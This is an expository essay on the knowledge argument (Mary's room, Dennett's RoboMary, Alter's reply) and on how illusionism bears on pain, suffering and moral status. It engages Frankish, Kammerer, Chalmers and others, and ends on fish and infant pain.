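Many physicalists agree that Mary learns something but deny that she learns a new fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* explains this with the example of John, who is in Amsterdam but thinks he is in Venice and has forgotten that he is John. He may know that John is in Amsterdam, and when he learns that *he* is in Amsterdam, he seems to learn the same fact in a new way. Likewise, Mary may already have known the fact about red but lacked the special concept that people get from seeing it.

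Dennett thinks that Mary learns nothing. In his 1991 version of the ending, her captors try to trick her by making a bright blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. She isn't surprised by the colour, and says at once that bananas are yellow and this one is blue. She explains that she could recognise it because she had already written down exactly how yellow and blue objects would affect her nervous system, including what thoughts she would have.

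Many readers didn't follow this, so Dennett explained in *Sweet Dreams* that he was supposing Mary had worked out in advance what each colour would be like for her. He joked that it took her 4,765 steps to deduce what red was like, and only another 300 for green. He admitted that he had made this up, but said that Jackson had also made up his claim that she would learn something. Dennett asked for an argument that she couldn't work it out in advance.

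The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin's story of Marianna helps to show what the blue banana story leaves out. Like Mary, Marianna grows up without seeing colour, but she then moves to a room with coloured chairs and abstract paintings. She now knows how several colours look but can't tell which of them other people see when they look at the sky. Dennett's Mary could easily solve Marianna's problem, because she could identify each colour by her own reactions to it. But that doesn't show that she knew how blue would look before she saw it. Dennett responds that if she knew everything about how she would react, it is far from clear what else there was to know.

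William Lycan took up Dennett's request for an argument. He said that what we know about seeing blue is ineffable, that we can only say "It's like ... this", and that nobody could deduce it from scientific information. Dennett replied that a few words are enough to tell someone what a triangle looks like, and that a novelist might need a few thousand to convey Paris by moonlight. Red might take a billion, and Mary could read them. This is a good reply if red is hard to describe only because it contains a great deal of information, like the torn edge of the Jello box. If colours also have simple qualities, no number of words would be enough. Lycan and Dennett each assume an answer to the question of whether colours have such qualities.

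### RoboMary

To show how Mary might work out what seeing colour is like, Dennett replaced her with a robot. RoboMary is a Mark 19, a model that normally has colour vision, but her cameras are black-and-white. The rest of her colour system is intact. While she waits for new cameras, she learns how other Mark 19s code a million shades. She then writes a program that looks up the usual colour of whatever she is viewing and adds the right code to the image, so that a ripe banana registers as yellow. She compares her codes with those of other Mark 19s looking at the same things and corrects any errors. When the colour cameras arrive, she switches off the program and notices no difference.

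An obvious objection is that RoboMary has given herself colour experiences early, much as Mary might by rubbing her closed eyes until she saw coloured spots. Dennett therefore imagines a RoboMary whose colour system is locked so that it registers only shades of grey. She cannot see or even imagine colours. She uses her spare memory to build a model of herself that is complete except for the lock. She looks at a tomato, which appears grey, and records all her reactions to it, including her beliefs and associations. Dennett calls this overall reaction state A. She then uses the model to find state B, the reaction she would have had if she had seen the tomato in colour. She identifies every difference between the two states and adjusts herself until she is in state B. In Dennett's view, she now knows what it is like to see red without ever having seen or imagined it.

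Some people will object that robots don't have colour experiences. Dennett thinks this begs the question, because he holds that humans are a kind of robot, and a physicalist can't simply assume that no robot could have experiences.

Torin Alter, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, makes a stronger objection. He accepts that someone could know what red is like without having seen it, since a bolt of lightning might happen to rearrange Mary's brain into the state that seeing a red rose would have left it in. But Jackson's argument requires only that nobody could *deduce* what red is like from physical facts, and RoboMary doesn't deduce it. She uses her knowledge of physics to put herself into a state in which she knows it. Alter compares two ways of learning that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees. You could prove it from Euclid's axioms, or a future neuroscientist could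 give you a device that puts your brain into the state of someone who knows it, but that works only while you think about the axioms. You would use the axioms either way, but you would deduce the answer only in the first case.

Alter thinks Dennett faces a dilemma. If state B already contains information about how red looks, RoboMary has cheated by putting herself into it. If B contains no such information, it is hard to see how being in B could let her know what red is like. Dennett replied that the objection relies on an "improbable and extravagant distinction" between deduction and other ways of using knowledge to enlighten oneself.

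Alter is right that the distinction matters, because Jackson's premise is about deduction. But if Mary may use only deduction, we can infer little about her from the fact that ordinary people would be surprised by red. Realists need a reason to think her deduction would fail. They could say that she can deduce only structure and dynamics from her lectures, and that how red looks is something more. But that claim is the disputed third premise of the structure argument, so Mary's story can't give it independent support. Dennett, in turn, assumes that knowing how red looks is nothing more than being in a state like B. Beaton (2005), in *What RoboDennett still doesn't know*, argues that the dispute depends on whether Dennett is right that no fact settles what makes up a person's experience.

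### Whether a feeling reveals its nature

Many people who side with Jackson think that Mary learns what an experience of red really is when she sees red. The general claim, which philosophers call revelation, is that a person can learn the essential nature of a feeling by having it and attending to it. This goes further than acquaintance, because someone can be directly aware of a thing without learning what it consists of.

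If revelation is true, feelings aren't physical in the usual sense. If a headache were a pattern of firing neurons, anyone who knew the nature of her headache would know that it involved neurons. But people had headaches for thousands of years without learning anything about neurons from them. So either a headache is not such a pattern, or having one doesn't reveal its whole nature. Dualists and many panpsychists choose the first option, and physicalists who think feelings are brain states choose the second.

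Illusionists go further and deny that introspection reveals even part of a felt quality, because they think there are no felt qualities. Frankish also says he can't see how a physical property could reveal itself to a physical system in the way that revelation requires. His reason is that, as with acquaintance, any process that informs a person about her brain could mislead her. By "physical" he means the structural and dispositional properties that scientists describe. A Russellian monist can reply that feelings are absolutely intrinsic properties, so his argument doesn't apply to them. She then has to explain how such a property could inform a person's thoughts, the difficulty that the chess pieces illustrated.

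Some evidence counts against the strongest form of revelation, the claim that having an experience reveals its whole nature. A note on a guitar string can seem simple until the listener learns to hear the higher note within it. If her first experience had revealed its whole nature, she would have had nothing more to discover about it. A defender could reply that the experience itself changed when she learned to listen, or that attention reveals only part of a feeling's nature. The second reply claims less, but it allows that the hidden part might be structural and physical.

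By 2014, Goff no longer thought our knowledge of our feelings was infallible, as he wrote in a comment under his post. He compared its justification to the kind we find in mathematics. This is a sensible change, since people make mistakes in mathematics without giving it up. But mathematicians can check one another's proofs, while nobody can check whether Goff has learned the nature of his pain by feeling it.

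### What pain is like in itself

When a patient says that her pain throbs, she tells her doctor what it is like. A philosopher may still ask what the pain is like *in itself*, and there are three quite different answers.

One answer is that pain is what it is because of its relations. It is more like an itch than like the smell of coffee, it is hard to ignore, and it makes people pull away from its source. Scientists could complete this answer, and the irregular shape of colour space makes it more believable, because a feeling with enough relations of its own can't easily change places with another. Anyone who gives this answer must accept that two creatures whose states match in every relation can't differ in what they feel, even if one is made of silicon. They must also accept that a patient who says "it feels like *this*", trying to point to something beyond all comparisons, has nothing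 further to point to.

Strong illusionists say that the question rests on a false assumption. In their view, the state we call pain has causes and effects, but it has no felt quality whose nature we could ask about. They therefore don't need to find a place for such a quality in physics, but they do need to explain why nearly everyone who considers the question thinks it has an answer. So far they have only sketches of how a brain might produce that conviction. Their view also implies that the pain of a broken leg lacks the quality that seems most obvious to the person feeling it.

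Russellian monists and many dualists say that pain has a nature which the sufferer knows and scientists can't describe. This view fits best with how pain seems. But it requires the sufferer to have a source of knowledge that no one else can check. Unless nothing else could play pain's role in the brain, defenders of this view must also admit that people would describe their pain in the same words if its nature were different.

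## What illusionism implies about pain and moral status

A torturer does wrong largely because the victim suffers. If no pain has the felt quality that realists believe in, it is unclear what would make the torture wrong. Galen Strawson wrote that if illusionists are right, then "no one has ever really caused anyone any pain".

### Pain as a set of reactions

Frankish (2024) argues in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* that illusionists do not deny that people feel pain, just as Hippocrates did not deny that people had seizures when he rejected the idea that epilepsy was a divine affliction. Illusionists and their critics can point to the same pains and disagree about what they are.

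A realist may accept this and still object that illusionists leave out whatever makes the state bad. Frankish replies that we can agree that pain is bad in itself, and not only because of what it leads to, without a theory of why it is bad. Our moral practices depend on that agreement.

Frankish's own theory replaces the feel of pain with a set of reactions. Someone in severe pain has a powerful sense that something is harming her body. It takes over her attention, disrupts her thoughts and makes her desperate for relief. She is restless, frightened and helpless. Frankish thinks the badness of pain consists in these reactions, each of which he understands by what it does. The reactions also reliably lead people to believe they are in a bad state, and he thinks this reliability justifies the belief. On this account, torture is wrong because the torturer deliberately puts someone into such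 a state and keeps her there.

One way to test the theory is to compare two imaginary people. The first has a pain with the feel that realists attribute to pain, but none of the reactions. He is relaxed, thinks about whatever he likes, doesn't want anything to stop and doesn't even believe that he is in pain. The second has all the reactions but no feel. Frankish doubts that he can imagine the first condition, but he is sure that it doesn't strike him as the worse of the two. People with pain asymbolia, whose pains don't distress them, are perhaps the nearest real example of the first condition, and their pain seems less bad for them than ordinary pain is for other people.

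This is good evidence that the reactions account for much of what is bad about pain. They may not account for all of it, because fear and desperation also seem to feel like something, and that may be part of why they are so bad. Frankish would explain those feelings the same way he explains pain, which will satisfy only people who already accept his approach.

### Piotr and his zombie twin

In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, Kammerer takes the worry more seriously. He imagines a man called Piotr who wakes every night and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. By morning he has forgotten it, and it has no lasting effect on his mind. Piotr has feelings in the realist's sense. His zombie twin spends the same hour in a state physically and functionally identical to Piotr's, including the desperate wish for it to stop, but has no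 such feelings.

Kammerer thinks both hours are bad but Piotr's is worse. If he is right, and we are all really like the twin, our pain is not as bad as we thought. Torture and factory farming may then be less bad too, since pain is part of what makes them bad. An illusionist could say that the twin's reactions make his hour exactly as bad as Piotr's feelings make Piotr's, but Kammerer thinks that would be an amazing coincidence. She could also deny that feelings would make anything worse if they existed. If she believes instead that *only* feelings could be good or bad, she has to conclude that nothing matters. Kammerer leans towards accepting that pain is somewhat less bad than people believe. He would find it strange if such a radical change in our view of the mind didn't change our values.

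Frankish denies that one hour is worse than the other. He imagines Piotr's hour by recalling the worst pain he has had and adding the thought that it involves something no description of functions could capture. He imagines the twin's hour by thinking of a few abstract items, such as desires and judgments, which seem less awful. But if illusionism is true, the pain he recalled was itself a functional state. If he could imagine the twin's state in full detail, he would be imagining the same state he recalled for Piotr, without the added thought.

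Kammerer had already considered a reply like this and thought it probably the best one for an illusionist who wants to leave the badness of pain unchanged. He hesitates because the reply implies that Piotr's hour should stop seeming worse to anyone fully convinced of illusionism, and it isn't obvious to him that this happens. He also describes a third man, Andrei, whose brain does everything Piotr's does but who feels bliss. Kammerer finds it unacceptable that Andrei's hour could be as bad as Piotr's. But because his brain works as Piotr's does, Andrei also desperately wants his state to stop and judges it awful. Readers who are sure that Andrei is fine may be picturing a man who is enjoying himself instead of the man Kammerer described.

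### Deciding who matters

As Kammerer uses the term, sentience is the capacity for phenomenally conscious states. Many philosophers think it decides which creatures matter morally. In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer argues that illusionists should stop thinking this, and so should physicalists who believe in feelings. People are confident that pain is bad mainly because it seems obvious when they attend to their own. But most physicalists admit that introspection misrepresents feelings in some ways. If it misleads us about what pain is, we have less reason to trust it about how bad pain is. Kammerer points out that most ancient Greeks saw nothing intrinsically wrong with slavery, so a moral judgment can seem obvious and be mistaken. His argument takes away our best reason for thinking that feelings have special value, though they may still have it.

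Kammerer suggests basing ethics on something like desire instead. On this view, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop and it doesn't. Biologists can study what animals want without first solving the problem of consciousness. Desires range from the simple preferences that some researchers attribute to bacteria to a person's lasting concern for someone else, and Kammerer thinks the more sophisticated ones matter more. So he doesn't expect to find a single line between creatures that matter and creatures that don't.

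Frankish also wants us to ask how we should care about a creature, rather than whether we should. But he still treats consciousness as a source of value and changes only the account of what it is. Kammerer thinks consciousness has no special importance, and that illusionists can't simply keep the convictions about pain that they got from introspection.

Kammerer's own argument may apply to desires too. Our confidence that our desires matter may come largely from how it feels to want something badly. He recommends defining desire purely by its function, which avoids relying on introspection, but he then has to explain why it is bad to frustrate a state defined that way.

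Realists think they have a simpler explanation. William Seager, whom Kammerer quotes, says that conscious states directly reveal their value to whoever has them. He thinks that calling something valuable when it has no connection to a conscious being is "completely empty and devoid of support". In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers tests a similar idea by imagining a runaway trolley that will kill either one conscious human or five zombies. He would save the human, and he suggests that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being. He is less certain when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. In practice he would kill the chicken, in case zombies matter.

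An illusionist will say that the trolley case assumes what is in dispute. If illusionism is right, everyone we have ever cared about belongs on Chalmers's second track, because there are no people of the kind he puts on the first. The case shows that many people value what they think zombies lack, but it gives no reason to believe that we have it.

Chalmers also rejects the narrower view that only creatures capable of pleasure or suffering matter morally. He imagines "Vulcans", who consciously see, think and pursue projects but never feel joy or distress, and says it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. Realists about consciousness therefore disagree about which conscious experiences make a creature matter morally.

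### Dennett on pain and suffering

Dennett (1978), in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, argued that no computer could fit the ordinary idea of pain because that idea contradicts itself, so nothing could fit it. People assume that pain is essentially awful and that nobody can be wrong about being in pain. But some patients who take morphine say that they still have the pain and no longer mind it. Either they are right and pain needn't be awful, or they are wrong and people can be mistaken about their own pain. Dennett expected physiologists to develop a better concept, which he thought a robot could in principle satisfy. He added that thoughtful people would meanwhile refrain from kicking such a robot.

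His later work was more about suffering than pain. In the last chapter of *Kinds of Minds* (1996), he imagined a medical miracle that packs a whole year's pain and misery into five terrible minutes, with no lasting damage. He would gladly have accepted this, even at double the total suffering, if he had thought it made sense. He thought it didn't, because suffering includes dread, aftermath and the damage to a person's plans, which can't be compressed into five minutes. For Dennett, a state is suffering only if it matters to a subject who lasts over time. How much a creature can suffer therefore depends on what it can do with its states, such as remember them, dread them or see what they mean for its future. He advised looking for suffering in how animals live rather than in something hidden in their brains.

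This account works well for bereavement or the loss of a job. It works less well for Piotr, whose nights seem terrible even though they spoil none of his plans, or for a baby with colic, who has no plans. Frankish's account handles both cases better, because the reactions he describes can all occur within the hour.

### Creatures that don't monitor themselves

Papineau has asked what Dennett's user illusion implies for animals and infants, who don't seem to monitor their own thoughts. If being conscious means being under an illusion that self-monitoring produces, they apparently aren't conscious, and it is hard to see why anyone should worry about their pain.

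One could accept that conclusion. In a passage Kammerer quotes, Luke Muehlhauser describes spraining his ankle at soccer, not noticing for five seconds, and then feeling a rush of pain. He hopes nothing like that rush happens to fish, but if an injured fish has only what he had in the first five seconds, he isn't sure he cares. He reports this intuition without endorsing it as his final view. The example also doesn't show that monitoring is what matters, because during those five seconds the sprain hadn't seized his attention or made him want relief, whereas a screaming baby's pain seems to have done both.

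Frankish gives the opposite answer. He thinks a conscious experience consists of the reactions themselves, and monitoring them only adds further reactions, including the belief that the experience has a special inner quality. A newborn without that belief can still be in a very bad state. Introspection may make pain worse, for instance by causing worry about one's health, but it can also bring comforts that less reflective creatures lack. This answers Papineau's question, but it means giving up the slogan that consciousness *is* an illusion. The illusion then explains only why people describe their experience as they do.

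Self-monitoring also varies in form and degree, so some animals may have a simple version of it. Even a creature with no phenomenal consciousness might deserve sympathy. Carruthers (2004), in *Suffering without Subjectivity*, argues that pain and grief could occur without phenomenal consciousness and still count as suffering.

The question has had practical consequences for infants. In his 1978 paper, Dennett recalled that in the 1940s some doctors operated on patients who had received only curare, which paralyses the muscles but doesn't relieve pain. Patients complained afterwards that they had felt every cut. Dennett suggested that the doctors may have disbelieved them because most were infants and small children. The doctors changed their minds only after a colleague took the drug himself and described what had happened.

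### A fish on a hook

Dennett began *Kinds of Minds* with a list of questions, including whether a hook through the lip hurts a fish as much as it would hurt you. Suppose biologists find that a hooked fish struggles, stops feeding for hours, rubs its lip on the gravel and later avoids the place where it was hooked, and that painkillers reduce all of this.

A realist who thinks that feelings are more than physical sees these findings only as possible signs of pain. She thinks the hook either feels like something to the fish or doesn't, and to find out, she needs a theory of which physical processes come with feelings. Different theories may give different answers. Frankish objects that she couldn't find out by experiment which theory is right. He adds that she can't trust her sympathy for the fish either, since evolution could have shaped it to respond only to physical signs.

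Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report on how to assess consciousness in AI systems, they argue that researchers can study which kinds of organisation go with which experiences without settling what experience is. People are the obvious place to start, because they can report what they experience. But a fish shares some features of the human brain and lacks others, and studies of people may not show which of these features matter for experience.

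Frankish thinks that what the biologists found is part of the fish's suffering, along with anything they have yet to learn about its attention, motives and nerves. Once they know all of this, they have nothing more to discover about whether it suffers. They might conclude that the hook produces some components of human pain, such as an urge to escape, but not others, such as fear about tomorrow. Kammerer would ask how strongly the fish wants the hook out, and Dennett would ask how the hook affects the rest of its life. So illusionists could agree on every fact about the fish and still disagree about how much the hook matters.

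There may also be no yes-or-no answer to whether a fish is conscious. Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, explains why, building on earlier work by Papineau, Peter Carruthers and Jonathan Birch. Suppose that when people feel pain, their brains use the cortex to broadcast information to many systems, including one for language. A fish might broadcast information about its lip without a cortex like ours or any language. We apply the word "conscious" to whatever introspection responds to in ourselves, and our use of the word doesn't settle which of these features another creature must share to count as conscious. Similarly, you can count every hair on a man's head and still find no fact about whether he is bald.

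Leonard Dung has replied that our beliefs about what consciousness does may be enough to single out one natural kind, which the fish would then either have or lack. Kammerer doubts this, because several natural kinds, some neural and some functional, probably occur together in human brains.

Frankish says that realists must draw a sharp line between creatures with feelings and creatures without them. That is true of realists who think feelings can't be reduced to anything physical. But a physicalist can believe in feelings and accept, as Papineau does, that the question of whether a creature has them sometimes has no answer.

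Kammerer concludes that if only a choice about words could settle whether the fish is conscious, its consciousness can't determine how we should treat it. Dennett recommended erring on the side of inclusiveness until we know the facts, because crediting a mindless thing with a mind is usually only silly, but ignoring real suffering is terrible. His advice is sensible if there is a fact we don't yet know. If there isn't one, more research won't remove the doubt, and the angler has to decide how much weight to give the fish's struggling and its urge to escape, which nobody disputes.
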